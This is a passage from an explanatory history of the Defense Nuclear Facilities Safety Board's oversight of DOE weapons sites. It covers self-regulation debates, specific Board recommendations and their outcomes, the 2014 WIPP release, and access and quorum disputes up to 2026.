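Bill Richardson, who became Secretary in August 1998, ended the effort in 1999, before the NRC and DOE had completed the minimum of six pilot tests. The Board had written to him in November 1998 that external regulation would harm national security, raise operating costs and do little to improve DOE's credibility. DOE's reports on the pilots also advised against external regulation. Their conclusions differed considerably from those of the NRC, which found DOE's estimates of transition costs too high.

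The Board's security argument could explain exempting weapons plants from outside regulation, but not why DOE should continue to regulate Lawrence Berkeley, which did no weapons work. Cost is the more plausible reason there. Political conditions were also unfavorable to outside regulation in 1999, when allegations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos made security the main concern in Congress. That October, Congress created the NNSA to run the weapons program inside DOE, leaving nuclear safety under self-regulation.

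### The dispute over secrecy, cost, expertise and credibility

The Board worried more that public hearings might harm the weapons program than that inspectors would learn secrets. It argued that opponents of nuclear weapons could use a licensing case to delay a plant for years, and pointed to a proposed uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana whose application had failed after several years of hearings. The Board also cited a 1997 court opinion that even a brief disruption of the weapons program could damage the credibility of the nuclear deterrent, although the judge had relied on statements from the officials who ran the program.

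Delay was a reasonable concern, but Congress could have limited it by narrowing public participation for defense plants, which DiNunno expected might be necessary. It could also have included a presidential exemption like the one in Senator Glenn's bill. As for secrecy, the NRC already licensed two private plants, in Tennessee and Virginia, that made highly enriched fuel for Navy reactors. Its staff could evidently handle sensitive defense work, although neither plant assembled weapons.

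The DNFSB also objected to ordinary enforcement, arguing that refusing a license would stop essential defense work and that fining DOE would take money from budgets that included safety. The argument about fines is sound for fines on the department itself but weaker for fines on contractors, which have profits to lose and which DOE was already fining. Dicus said the NRC could regulate DOE, its contractors or both, depending on the site.

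The two sides were partly estimating different costs. The Board assumed that an outside regulator would add to the cost of DOE's own safety staff. The NRC thought the change might save money overall if DOE reduced its supervision to roughly what a parent company would provide. Yet the Ahearne committee had wanted DOE to keep a strong internal safety system, which limited how much supervision DOE could cut. Three small sites were too few to establish the cost for the whole complex, as Dicus herself said.

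The NRC's lack of experience with weapons was a good reason to hesitate about choosing it as the regulator. The NRC was also cautious because its staff was at its smallest in 20 years. DiNunno preferred to enlarge the Board, which already specialized in DOE's most dangerous facilities, rather than distract the NRC from commercial plants. An enlarged Board could have used its existing experts to enforce binding rules. The shortage of expertise was therefore relevant to which agency should regulate, but did not settle whether DOE should continue to regulate itself.

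Supporters expected public trust to improve because the NRC did more of its work in the open and did not produce weapons. The Board replied that DOE would earn trust by working safely and cooperating with local citizens' groups. Supporters considered the NRC's independence from the weapons program the main benefit of outside regulation, but the Board worried that an agency with no stake in the program might stop work that the president and Congress wanted. DiNunno accepted that outside regulation might increase public confidence but saw no proof that it would make the plants much safer than good internal management with advice from the Board.

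Both agencies also had a stake in O'Leary's plan, which would have closed the Board and given the NRC more staff and money. Dicus told Congress, however, that the NRC was not seeking the work. In 1996, in the fifth annual report that Congress had required, the Board said it needed no additional authority, so anyone who wanted Congress to strengthen it could not count on its support.

### The plutonium plant that lost its outside regulator

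In 1998, while the pilots were under way, Congress added one new plutonium plant to the 1974 list of facilities subject to NRC licensing. The plant, the Mixed Oxide Fuel Fabrication Facility at Savannah River, was to turn surplus weapons plutonium into fuel for commercial reactors. The NRC authorized construction in 2005, and work began in 2007.

DOE canceled the project in 2018, after years of delays and rising costs. By then the NNSA had proposed using the unfinished building to make at least 50 plutonium pits a year. The NRC does not license the new project, the Savannah River Plutonium Processing Facility, because the 1998 provision applies only to plants making fuel for licensed commercial reactors. The NNSA is responsible for the plant and its nuclear safety, under DOE's rules and with advice from the Board.

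The building's work after the conversion is at least as hazardous as what was first planned. The fuel plant would have handled plutonium mainly as an oxide powder, which is dangerous to inhale but does not burn. A pit plant melts and machines plutonium metal, the material that burned at Rocky Flats. Supporters of the current arrangement can argue that the country needs pits on schedule and that a license dispute might delay them. But the NRC, an independent regulator, oversaw the same site and much of the same structure when the building was meant to make fuel, so an inability to oversee large amounts of plutonium cannot be the reason it lost that role when the purpose changed to pits.

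### The naval reactors program

The best counterexample to the argument against self-regulation is the program that designs and supports the reactors in the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. The Navy and DOE run it jointly. Its director sets and enforces its nuclear safety requirements, and neither the NRC nor the Board has authority over him. DOE's general standards do not automatically bind the program either. For example, DOE's standard on authorizing contractors' nuclear work lets the director apply its requirements as he thinks appropriate, under Executive Order 12344 (DOE, 2025).

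The program reports thousands of reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. Two nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* and the *Scorpion*, sank in the 1960s, but the Navy did not attribute either loss to a nuclear accident. Much of the detailed record is classified, so outsiders cannot check it the way they can check an NRC licensee's. But a serious release of radiation in a foreign harbor would have been hard to hide, and the program's record is clearly better than that of DOE's production reactors in the 1980s.

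Several differences could account for this. The executive order, which President Reagan signed in 1982, gives the director an eight-year term and responsibility for the reactors from design to disposal. A director who expects to stay that long is more likely to face the consequences of postponing a repair. The program also employs its own specialists to approve designs and train operators, whereas DOE's safety branch at Savannah River lacked comparable expertise in 1988.

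The Navy's technology is also more uniform. It builds many ships around a few reactor designs, so engineers can apply a lesson from one ship to others. Hanford, Rocky Flats and Pantex each did different work, often in old buildings with no equivalent elsewhere.

The program also has more direct incentives to be cautious. Sailors live close to the reactor, and ports might refuse nuclear-powered ships after a serious accident, so a safety failure would quickly become a military problem. At Savannah River, managers could put off safety work for years before the delay reduced production.

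The naval program has sent new reactor designs to the NRC and its expert advisers for review, although their advice does not bind it. Its record shows that self-regulation can work when the agency has technical skill, stable leadership and a strong interest in avoiding accidents, but one program is not enough to tell which of these matters most. Congress could legislate an eight-year term for the head of the weapons complex, but building a similarly skilled engineering staff would take much longer, and no law could make a plant's managers as exposed to an accident as a submarine's crew is.

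## What the Board's recommendations achieved, 1989–2024

By the end of 2024 the Board had issued 63 formal recommendations. DOE rejected one outright, and by July 2026 the Board had closed 60. These figures may overstate how effective the advisory system was, because the Board sometimes closed a recommendation before DOE had finished carrying it out, and DOE sometimes accepted one without promising to do what the Board had asked.

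### How many recommendations, and how long they took

The Board issued nearly half of its recommendations in its first five years, when it was working through the problems of the 1980s. The number then fell sharply, as the list in the Department of Energy's *Board Recommendations* shows. Ordinary letters and staff reports increased for a time and later declined too, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Organizational Assessment* (2018), which the Board commissioned.

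| Period | Formal recommendations | All public documents sent to DOE |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 31 | 476 |
| 1995–1999 | 8 | 1,333 |
| 2000–2004 | 8 | 983 |
| 2005–2009 | 5 | 614 |
| 2010–2014 | 6 | 511 |
| 2015–2019 | 3 | 160 (to July 2018) |
| 2020–2024 | 2 | No count |

Each recommendation's number begins with its year, so 94-1 was the first of 1994. The most recent, 2023-1, did not reach DOE until January 2024. It concerned trucks carrying radioactive material around Los Alamos, where the contractor had not analyzed accidents such as a crash off a steep cliff.

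Many implementation plans took far longer than the one year the 1988 act normally allows. The dates in the Department of Energy's *Recommendation 2014-1, Emergency Preparedness and Response* show that the Board closed that recommendation after a little more than three years. Recommendation 2010-1, on the analysis of severe accidents, took almost six years to close, as ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Closes DOE Public- and Worker-Protection Directive Recommendation* (2016) reported. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Recommendations* lists a 2000 recommendation on safety equipment as closed in August 2007. Thirteen of the 49 recommendations issued by 2007 were still open that year, according to the Department of Energy's *About Board Recommendations*.

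Some delays were not DOE's fault, because the recommendations required it to rewrite standards for every site or to treat tons of dangerous material. But DOE could also take years over a narrower matter. In early 2014, it was still asking the Board to close a 2002 recommendation about safety measures that relied on an operator to act correctly, such as by shutting a valve (ExchangeMonitor).

The Board could close a recommendation even if DOE had not removed the hazard. According to the National Academy of Public Administration, the Board usually closed a recommendation when DOE had done most of the work and planned the rest. In 2008 the Board closed a 1997 recommendation on storing uranium-233, which can be used in weapons, after determining that DOE was no longer taking corrective action.

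The recommendation on emergency preparedness also ended ambiguously. In February 2017 the Board told DOE that its revised plan "will not effectively implement the Recommendation" (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2017). In October the Board wrote again about weaknesses at Los Alamos, and in December it closed the recommendation.

### Whether DOE ever rejected a recommendation

By November 2018, no secretary of energy had completely and finally rejected a formal recommendation from the Board, but DOE had refused parts of two. Offenhauer wrote in 2009 that secretaries had accepted every formal recommendation in the Board's first two decades, and the National Academy of Public Administration repeated in November 2018 that no secretary had ever rejected one.

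Recommendation 2010-1 concerned the worst radiation dose that an accident might give a member of the public. DOE used a guideline of 25 rem, about 40 times what an average American receives in a year, but did not treat it as a limit. The Board wanted clear requirements to keep doses below that figure. Secretary Steven Chu declined in February 2011. Lobsenz reported in *DOE Rejects Firm Radiation Release Limit For Its Sites* that this was the first time DOE had refused a formal recommendation. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2011) called Chu's answer "a partial rejection", reaffirmed its advice and clarified some details. Chu replied in May that the clarification allowed for flexibility (Department of Energy (2011)), and DOE produced a plan that September. That year, the Board also concluded that DOE had rejected two parts of a recommendation on mixing waste at Hanford (Department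 of Energy (2011)).

In 2019 DOE rejected all of Recommendation 2019-2, on Savannah River's tritium facilities. The next recommendation, 2020-1, shows that DOE could accept a recommendation without committing to much. It arose from DOE's August 2018 proposal to amend Part 830, the regulation on safety management at nuclear facilities. Among other changes, DOE would no longer have to approve contractors' annual updates to their safety analyses. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board submitted its objections through the ordinary public comment process and received no formal response from DOE.

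The Board then used its most formal power. The dispute went through these steps, according to the Department of Energy's *Recommendation 2020-1, Nuclear Safety Requirements* and the Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision* (2021):

- **February 2020:** The Board recommended stronger requirements for aging buildings, safety analyses and DOE's own approvals, including changes to Part 830.
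- **June 2020:** DOE accepted part of the recommendation but refused every change to Part 830. The Board complained that DOE had given no substantive technical reasons.
- **October 2020:** DOE issued its amended regulation.
- **June 2021:** The Board revised and reaffirmed the recommendation.
- **September 2021:** Secretary Jennifer Granholm accepted it, but wrote that DOE could not "commit to a specific outcome in a future rulemaking." She promised an analysis of whether to propose changes.
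- **June 2022:** DOE sent its implementation plan. The recommendation was still open in July 2026.

DOE had a legal reason for its caution, because federal law requires an agency to consider public comments before it settles on a rule. But the law did not prevent DOE from proposing the changes the Board wanted. Granholm also agreed to an independent review of how contractors prepared their safety analyses, but denied that the amended regulation raised any safety concern. DOE counted this response as full acceptance.

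### Unstable plutonium and corroding fuel: Recommendation 94-1

When the United States stopped making plutonium and pits around the end of the Cold War, it left material at every stage of production. Tanks and packages meant for short-term use became long-term storage. In Recommendation 94-1, dated May 26, 1994, the Board described several dangers:

- Savannah River had tens of thousands of gallons of liquid containing plutonium and similar elements in tanks that could leak.
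- At Hanford, used reactor fuel was corroding underwater in the K-East Basin, which had already leaked into the ground near the Columbia River.
- Rocky Flats and other sites had packed plutonium in plastic. Radiation breaks plastic down into gases such as hydrogen, which can burst a package or leave the metal easier to ignite.

The Board wanted DOE to deal with the most urgent items within two to three years and to bring all plutonium metal and oxide up to a new storage standard within about eight years.

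DOE accepted the recommendation in August 1994. By 1996 Savannah River had turned its main stock of plutonium solution into solid metal, roughly when the Board wanted. Hanford was much slower, and did not finish removing about 2,100 metric tons of fuel from its two K Basins until 2004. In early 2000 the Board issued Recommendation 2000-1, which asked DOE to tackle the remaining material in order of risk. The Board closed it in December 2013, more than 19 years after DOE accepted the 1994 recommendation. By then DOE had met 47 of its 50 commitments, according to the trade reporter Fletcher.

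This was probably the Board's most valuable recommendation in physical terms, because it led to a program that put tons of dangerous material into safer forms. DOE might have done some of the work anyway, since Secretary Hazel O'Leary had ordered a review of plutonium storage two months before the Board acted. That review found 299 weaknesses at 13 sites. The Board added a target date, and DOE's plan then listed commitments that outsiders could check.

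### Earthquake and fire at Los Alamos: Recommendation 2009-2

Los Alamos handles plutonium in PF-4, a 1970s building close to where people live. In the worst accident analysts considered, an earthquake would knock over glove boxes and start a fire, and smoke carrying plutonium would escape from the damaged building.

In December 2008 the NNSA approved a safety analysis for PF-4 that departed significantly from the accepted method, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Safety Analysis Requirements for Defining Adequate Protection* (2010). The analysis put the public dose from a fire there at more than 100 times DOE's 25-rem guideline, even after allowing for the building's safety systems. The true dose would probably have been lower, since these analyses assume unfavorable conditions at every step. But the calculation was meant to show whether the safety systems were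 good enough, and the NNSA approved the analysis even though it showed they were not.

In Recommendation 2009-2, issued in October 2009, the Board asked for immediate steps to reduce the risk of fire and the amount of plutonium that could escape, followed by lasting improvements to the building. DOE accepted the recommendation in February 2010. The laboratory removed combustible material, limited the amount of plutonium on the main floor, and began to brace glove boxes and strengthen the structure.

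By 2011 the laboratory's revised dose estimate was below the guideline. In 2012 the Board objected that the calculation relied on optimistic figures and that the dose could still be several times the guideline. New engineering studies also raised doubts about whether the building would remain standing. According to the Department of Energy's *Rec. 2010-1 Safety Analysis Requirements for Defining Adequate Protection*, in January 2013 the Board gave the Department's leaders 60 days to report on how well the public and workers were protected against earthquakes.

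The recommendation was still open in March 2013 (Department of Energy), and the Board closed it within the next five and a half years. In August 2023 the Board called the laboratory's earthquake risk assessment work commendable (Department of Energy). But an October 2025 Board review found that PF-4's safety case still depended partly on assumptions that nobody could verify. Shetty (2025) reports in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* that DOE had delayed improvements to glove boxes and fire protection while it upgraded the building to make more pits.

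PF-4 is good evidence that outside review can find safety problems that an operating agency has allowed. The early measures were cheap and reduced the danger within about two years. The more expensive ones competed with production for money and time, and some were unfinished 16 years after the recommendation.

### Safety culture at Hanford: Recommendation 2011-1

Hanford's Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant is meant to turn the waste in the site's underground tanks into glass. Engineers designing the plant disagreed about whether jets of liquid could keep the waste properly mixed. If solids settled in a vessel, they could trap hydrogen or let too much plutonium collect in one place. Some vessels would stand in sealed rooms that nobody could enter once the plant was running, so it was important to settle the question before construction finished.

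In July 2010 Walter Tamosaitis, a research manager for the subcontractor URS, lost his position on the project soon after he listed his technical concerns. He wrote to the Board, which interviewed 45 witnesses and examined thousands of documents. In June 2011 the Board concluded in Recommendation 2011-1 that the behavior of managers at DOE and its contractors discouraged people from raising safety problems. It asked the Secretary to take personal charge of improving the project's safety culture, the habits and attitudes that determine whether people report problems and managers act on them.

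In a statement published by KNKX, a DOE spokeswoman said the department was committed to "a questioning, safety-driven attitude" and would review the recommendations closely. DOE accepted the recommendation within weeks but disputed some of the findings. The Board's investigation also led DOE to correct its own earlier judgment. Its safety inspectors had been largely reassuring about the project in 2010, but they returned after the recommendation and reported in January 2012 that many employees were reluctant to challenge management's decisions.

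DOE completed its planned actions, which included training for senior managers and reviews of other sites. The Board closed the recommendation in fiscal year 2019, more than seven years after issuing it (Department of Energy). There is less evidence that employees became safer from retaliation. URS dismissed Tamosaitis in 2013 and Donna Busche, a safety manager who had testified to the Board, in 2014. The company denied retaliating and later paid Tamosaitis $4.1 million to settle his lawsuit. In 2016, while the recommendation was still open, GAO found that DOE was reluctant to punish contractors for retaliation.

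It is easier to verify that a bad design was stopped than that a workplace's attitudes changed. In 2012 DOE halted construction of the part of the plant with the mixing problem until engineers could solve it. The halt supports the critics on the technical question, but DOE's own engineers and outside reviewers had also raised doubts about mixing, so the Board was not solely responsible for the decision.

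### Tritium at Savannah River: Recommendation 2019-2

Savannah River loads tritium into the containers that go inside warheads. Tritium is a gas that spreads easily, and in a fire it can turn into radioactive water vapor, which the body absorbs much more readily than the gas. On June 11, 2019, the Board warned that an accident in the tritium buildings could give a significant number of people radiation sickness or kill them. It recommended stronger safety controls, better safety management and interim steps to reduce the danger.

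DOE refused on September 10. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Notice of Availability of the Report* (2020) explains that DOE considered the protection from existing programs adequate and expected work already under way to deal with the Board's concerns. DOE also argued that a separate response to the Board would duplicate this work and slow it down. The NNSA pointed to a new, nearly complete safety analysis, better emergency planning, and a new building designed to withstand earthquakes.

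The Board reaffirmed the recommendation on December 5. It acknowledged that DOE's plans addressed the right issues, but doubted that they would "fully address the high consequences to workers" in the short or long term. DOE made its refusal final on January 3, 2020, having taken less than seven months to do so. The 1988 act gave the Board no further step to take.

The two agencies also disagreed about why DOE had rejected the recommendation. The Board feared it was because most of the people at risk worked for DOE or its contractors and were not members of the public outside the site (Leone (2020), in *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle*). The NNSA insisted that it disagreed with the Board's analysis, not its authority. The Board had some reason for its suspicion, because DOE was challenging its jurisdiction over workers' safety in a separate dispute at the time.

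DOE's argument about duplication has some merit, because an implementation plan takes staff time to write and report on. But part of the improvement depended on a new building that DOE had only just asked Congress to fund, and workers were still using the old ones. Because DOE rejected the recommendation, it did not have to send the Board a plan with dates. The Board could still inspect the buildings and ask for reports, but it could not hold DOE to a schedule.

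### The 2013 stoppage at Los Alamos

On June 27, 2013, the director of Los Alamos, Charles McMillan, stopped most work in PF-4 because of weaknesses in criticality safety. Staff had repeatedly broken the limits on how much plutonium could be in one place and how close together the pieces could be. In August 2011, technicians had put eight plutonium rods side by side to take a photograph. No chain reaction occurred. Several of the laboratory's criticality specialists left in the following years, and the rest could not keep up with the work. The laboratory restarted operations in PF-4 in stages over about three years.

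The Board had anticipated the general problem in 1997, when it asked DOE in Recommendation 97-2 to preserve expertise in criticality safety as experienced people retired. When the Board closed the recommendation in 2003, it required DOE to keep reporting on the subject every year. The Board's staff examined the Los Alamos program in May 2013, and the Board sent the staff's criticisms to DOE in July, a few weeks after McMillan had stopped work.

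The Board never issued a formal recommendation on criticality safety at Los Alamos, although it had done so for Y-12 in 1994. It had an inspector at the laboratory and knew of the 2011 incident, so it could have pressed DOE sooner. DOE had received and accepted the broader warning 16 years earlier. In its annual criticality safety report for 2016, DOE still rated Los Alamos as the only site that did not meet expectations.

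### The 2014 release at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico is a mine in a salt bed, about 2,150 feet underground, where DOE buries plutonium-contaminated waste from weapons work. On February 5, 2014, a salt-hauling truck caught fire in the mine. Workers escaped, but several needed treatment for smoke inhalation. On the night of February 14, a drum of waste burst in another part of the mine. The ventilation system switched to its filters, but some air leaked past them and carried a little plutonium and americium to the surface. Tests found low levels of contamination in 22 workers.

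The drum came from Los Alamos, where workers had mixed nitrate salts with a wheat-based cat litter to soak up liquid. Nitrates make organic material burn more fiercely, and the mixture heated up until the drum failed. WIPP did not resume burying waste until January 2017.

The Board had warned DOE about the risk of fire underground at WIPP. In 2011 its staff criticized how the site dealt with that risk, and DOE's investigation of the truck fire found serious weaknesses in the same area. Fixing those weaknesses might have prevented the fire but not the release, which had a different cause. The Board is not known to have warned about the cat litter, and none of its recommendations dealt with how Los Alamos packed this waste.

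After the accidents, the Board issued Recommendation 2014-1, partly because of how DOE had responded to them (Nartker and Fletcher, *DOE Submits Implementation Plan for DNFSB Emergency Response Recommendation*, 2015). The Board asked DOE to strengthen its emergency programs throughout the complex (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, *Emergency Preparedness and Response*, 2014). DOE sent its plan in April 2015, 14 months after the release.

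In May 2014 the Board closed a ten-year-old recommendation on how DOE supervised dangerous nuclear work. The decision is hard to explain, because in the letter closing it the chairman, Peter Winokur, mentioned recent shortcomings in federal oversight at Los Alamos and WIPP and admitted that the Board had not fully verified one part of DOE's plan. He asked DOE for a further report within six months (ExchangeMonitor 2014).

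New Mexico could do more, because the waste was chemically hazardous as well as radioactive. In December 2014 the state proposed fines of about $54 million against DOE and its contractors for breaking hazardous-waste rules at WIPP and Los Alamos. DOE settled the next year by agreeing to pay for about $73 million of road, water and other projects. But the state had already regulated both sites before the accident, and EPA had certified WIPP for radioactive waste, and the drum still reached the mine although both regulators had binding powers.

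### How outsiders and insiders judged the Board

Opinions of the Board were mostly favorable until about 2010. Offenhauer described its authority as "effectively action-forcing" because secretaries had to answer in public. She wrote her history for the Board, under its agreement with the Library of Congress, and finished it before DOE's first refusals.

The National Academy of Public Administration was much more critical in 2018. Its panel considered the Board's mission as important as ever but judged that the Board had recently underperformed. The Board had sent DOE an average of 221 public documents a year from 1994 to 2006, but only 57 a year from 2013 to 2017. The panel called the Board's recent written contribution "negligible" and blamed much of the decline on disagreements among the Board's members. The members said the number had fallen because they had already dealt with the easiest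 problems, had fewer staff to do reviews, and now combined several reviews in one document.

A count of documents is a crude measure, as the National Academy's researchers acknowledged. One letter about PF-4 may matter more than 50 about minor defects. The interviews they conducted are more informative:

- **DOE officials** said that the Board's documents "nibble around the edges of safety" and ignored costs. Some raised problems that DOE had already fixed. The officials wanted the Board to concentrate on larger risks.
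- **Contractors** at two sites said that the Board's advice was valuable, though it sometimes went beyond its proper role.
- **Congressional staff** had only a modest familiarity with the Board's work.
- **Watchdog groups** relied on the weekly reports from the Board's resident inspectors, which DOE's site officials and contractors also found useful.

DOE's criticisms are credible, even though it was the agency under review and had an interest in less intrusive oversight, because the same officials praised the inspectors and asked for more discussion with the Board's members. The congressional staff's answers are more worrying for the advisory system, because Congress was supposed to apply the pressure that the Board could not.

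Former members disagreed about whether the Board was still needed. Sean Sullivan, its chairman in 2017, thought DOE's own safety oversight had improved enough to make the Board redundant, and he privately proposed abolishing it. Joyce Connery, who chaired the Board before and after him, led it in 2021 when it reaffirmed its recommendation on DOE's safety rules.

GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) found that the Board's management had improved. The Board had fully addressed 36 of the 41 recommendations that GAO and other reviewers had made to it, and staff morale had risen. In fiscal year 2024 it sent DOE 20 letters with technical reports, half of which required an answer. In one, the Board questioned the design of Savannah River's new pit plant, which relied on workers to notice a spill or fire with their own senses and leave before they received any dose. GAO was reviewing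 the Board's management and did not try to measure whether the weapons complex had become safer.

### Why the Board's effect is hard to measure

The ideal test of the Board's effect would compare weapons plants under its oversight with similar plants outside it, but no good comparison exists. The Board has overseen most of the weapons complex since 1989, and Congress added weapons assembly and testing in 1991, so the gap was too short to show a difference in accident records. DOE's civilian laboratories are outside the Board's jurisdiction, but few of them handle comparable amounts of plutonium. The naval reactors program is also a poor comparison because it does different work and has unusually strong management. Comparing sites with and without a resident inspector would not help either, because the Board sends inspectors to the most hazardous sites.

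A comparison over time is also difficult because several things changed at once. Around 1989 DOE tied contractors' fees more closely to safety, the last production reactors stopped, and environmental regulators began to enforce their rules at the plants. Congress had just given DOE the power to fine its contractors. An improvement in the 1990s could have come from any of these changes.

The most serious accidents are too rare to show a trend. The last criticality accident at a US nuclear facility was in Idaho in 1978, so the complex had already gone 11 years without one when the Board started work. If catastrophic accidents happened on average once every 50 years without the Board and once every 100 years with it, the chance of having none in 35 years would be about 50 percent without the Board and 70 percent with it. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence that the Board had halved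 the risk.

Claims that the Board prevented accidents are also hard to check, because nobody can identify the accidents that would otherwise have happened. The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, a coalition of advocacy groups, wrote in September 2025 that the Board's recommendations had saved millions of dollars by preventing accidents and by leading DOE to change or cancel facilities (Shetty). The claim about canceled facilities is easier to check. At Savannah River, for example, the Board warned in 1996 that a new process for treating tank waste produced benzene, a flammable vapor, in ways that DOE did not understand. DOE did the experiments the Board asked for, found that it could not control the benzene at the production rate it needed, and abandoned the process in 1998 after spending about half a billion dollars.

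The most useful evidence comes from individual cases like this one, in which DOE's position before the Board's advice is on record. At PF-4, the NNSA had already approved the safety analysis, and at Hanford, DOE's inspectors had already given a largely favorable opinion. DOE changed course in both cases after the Board intervened. The Board's influence is less certain in the case of the leftover plutonium, because DOE was already studying the problem. But researchers know most about the disputes that were documented. If an inspector persuaded a plant manager to fix a pump the same afternoon, the repair might appear only in a weekly report or not be recorded at all.

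## Disputes over the Board's access, membership and survival, 2012–2026

The Board can influence DOE only if its staff can see what happens at the weapons sites and it has enough members to act on what they find. Its access and membership have both become less certain since 2012. Congress gave DOE early access to the Board's advice, a chairman of the Board tried to have it abolished, and DOE twice restricted what the Board's staff could see. By July 2026 the Board had one member and could no longer issue recommendations.

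### The 2013 amendments

In 2012 Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee complained that heavy oversight was slowing the weapons laboratories and raising their costs. The House passed a defense bill that May that would have moved much of the authority over safety at NNSA sites from DOE headquarters to the NNSA itself. The White House objected, and most of the plan did not survive. But the final act for fiscal 2013, which President Barack Obama signed on January 2, 2013, did amend the Board's founding law:

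- The Board must send the Secretary of Energy a draft of each recommendation. He has 30 days to comment, and the Board can give him longer, before it issues the final version.
- The Board must "specifically assess risk" in its recommendations whenever it has enough data.
- Each member has one vote and full access to the Board's information, so a chairman cannot keep papers from the others.
- The Board's mission is to advise the Secretary in his role as "operator and regulator" of the plants. Self-regulation had until then followed from the exemptions in older laws, and Congress now stated it outright.

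Seeing a draft early lets DOE correct mistakes before they become public, and the Board must publish the Secretary's comments with the final text. But DOE can also press for softer wording while nobody outside the two agencies knows what the Board first proposed. The amendment delayed publicity, which was the main pressure the Board could apply.

It is hard to tell whether the draft stage has weakened the Board's advice, because the Board has issued only six recommendations since it was introduced, beginning with 2014-1 on emergency preparedness. The draft stage did not prevent open disagreement, as DOE saw the 2019 tritium recommendation in draft and still rejected all of it.

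The duty to assess risk was reasonable in principle, because DOE has limited money and some hazards matter more than others. But the worst accidents are so rare that there is little data on how often they happen. The duty applied only "whenever sufficient data exists", so the Board could still give advice without a risk assessment when the data was lacking.

### A chairman's proposal to abolish the Board

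In March 2017 President Donald Trump told federal agencies to suggest ways to reorganize the government, including by closing agencies. Sean Sullivan, a former Navy submarine officer whom Trump had made chairman of the Board that January, replied in June with a letter to the White House budget director, Mick Mulvaney. Sullivan proposed abolishing the Board, or at least shrinking it, and called it a relic of the Cold War. Closing it would save about $31 million a year. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization, made the letter public in October.

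Sullivan's argument had some merit. In 1988 DOE had few safety regulations it could enforce with fines and a weak inspection staff at headquarters. By 2017 it had Part 830, the power to fine most of its contractors, and an Office of Enterprise Assessments that inspected sites independently of the managers who ran them. Answering the Board also took DOE's time and sometimes led to costly project changes.

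But DOE's inspectors and the managers they inspected all worked for the same Secretary. In 2010 the inspectors were largely reassuring about Hanford's waste treatment plant, but the Board later found that employees there were afraid to raise problems. The saving was tiny compared with a weapons budget of about $9 billion a year.

Only Congress could abolish the Board, and the administration did not ask it to. Sullivan resigned early in 2018. In August, his successor, Bruce Hamilton, announced a reorganization that would have cut the staff to 79 and placed more inspectors at the sites. People at the sites valued the resident inspectors more than any other part of the Board, so the idea had some merit. But it would also have left fewer headquarters engineers to check calculations such as the earthquake dose estimates for PF-4. Congress barred the Board from spending money on the plan.

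### DOE Order 140.1

DOE issued Order 140.1, on dealings with the Board, in May 2018. It replaced a manual from 2001. Exchange Monitor's *DOE Complying With DNFSB Info. Requests So Far in 2021* (2021) describes it as a move to limit the Board's contacts with DOE and contractor personnel. The order narrowed access in four ways:

- It defined public health and safety as the protection of people outside a site's boundary. Workers at the site fell outside the definition.
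- It left out buildings in DOE's lower hazard categories, where an accident would mainly affect people inside or close by.
- It allowed DOE to withhold drafts and records of internal deliberations.
- It told contractors to clear their answers to the Board with DOE.

DOE argued that the order clarified who was responsible for what and let the department present a single position. A regulator does need some privacy to debate a decision, and contractors had sometimes received requests from the Board's staff without DOE managers' knowledge.

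The Board replied that the order conflicted with its founding law, and it held three public hearings on the order between August 2018 and February 2019. The most damaging part was the order's definition of the public, which excluded workers at the sites. The people who die in criticality accidents are usually workers standing next to the vessel. The Board's concern about the tritium buildings at Savannah River was also mostly for workers, so much of that recommendation would have fallen outside its jurisdiction under DOE's definition.

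The limits on drafts and on contractors mattered because much of the Board's useful work took place before a decision, when an engineer could still change a design cheaply. If DOE released only finished documents, the Board could do little except object to decisions that managers had already defended to their superiors.

### Congress's reply and the 2022 memorandum

Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, which became law in December 2019. The act changed the Board's guarantee of "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access." According to PolicyRisk's summary of the current law, *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy*, the Secretary can refuse access only if the person asking lacks the right security clearance or does not need the information for the job.

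| Subject | Order 140.1, 2018 | Fiscal 2020 defense law |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | The public beyond the site boundary | The public, and employees and contractors at the site |
| Facilities | Lower-hazard buildings left out | All defense nuclear facilities, whatever their hazard category |
| Grounds for refusing information | Included drafts and internal deliberations | No clearance, or no need to know |

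The act also set a minimum staff of 110, which ruled out cuts as large as Hamilton had planned. It required the Board to tell Congress twice a year which written requests the Secretary had denied.

The 2020 law also sharply limited members' ability to stay on after their terms ended. The 1988 rules had allowed this, and some members had stayed for years. Critics of the Board had urged Congress to bring in new people. The limit made sense if presidents and the Senate filled seats promptly, but if they did not, an expired term would now leave a seat empty.

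DOE revised its order in June 2020, but the disputes continued. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board told Congress that July that it had faced delays and one outright denial in six months. In October GAO recommended that the two agencies put their arrangements in writing, and in 2021 Congress directed them to do so. They signed a memorandum of understanding on February 17, 2022, and a supplementary agreement that May. These set out how the Board's staff would get documents, attend meetings and comment on DOE's safety standards while DOE was still drafting them.

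Relations had already improved. Exchange Monitor's *DOE green-lighted DNFSB access to nuclear sites in first half of 2022* (2022) reported that DOE refused no requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022. The change of administration in January 2021 may have helped as much as the new law, since the first year without denials came before the memorandum. The memorandum set no penalty for violations, so it depended on whether later Secretaries were willing to honor it.

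| Six months ending | Requests that DOE explicitly denied |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1 |
| June 2021 | 0 |
| December 2021 | 0 |
| June 2022 | 0 |
| June 2025 | 0 |
| December 2025 | 0, but with long delays |
| June 2026 | 8 |

### From a quorum to a single member

DNFSB's *Press Releases* records that the Board twice lost its three-member quorum. Jessie Hill Roberson left in October 2023, leaving two members. Patricia Lee, a scientist whom President Joe Biden had nominated in July 2023, restored the quorum when she joined in September 2024. The Board lost it again about four months later, when Joyce Connery left in January 2025. Biden had announced in May 2024 that he would nominate William White to another seat, but White never joined the Board.

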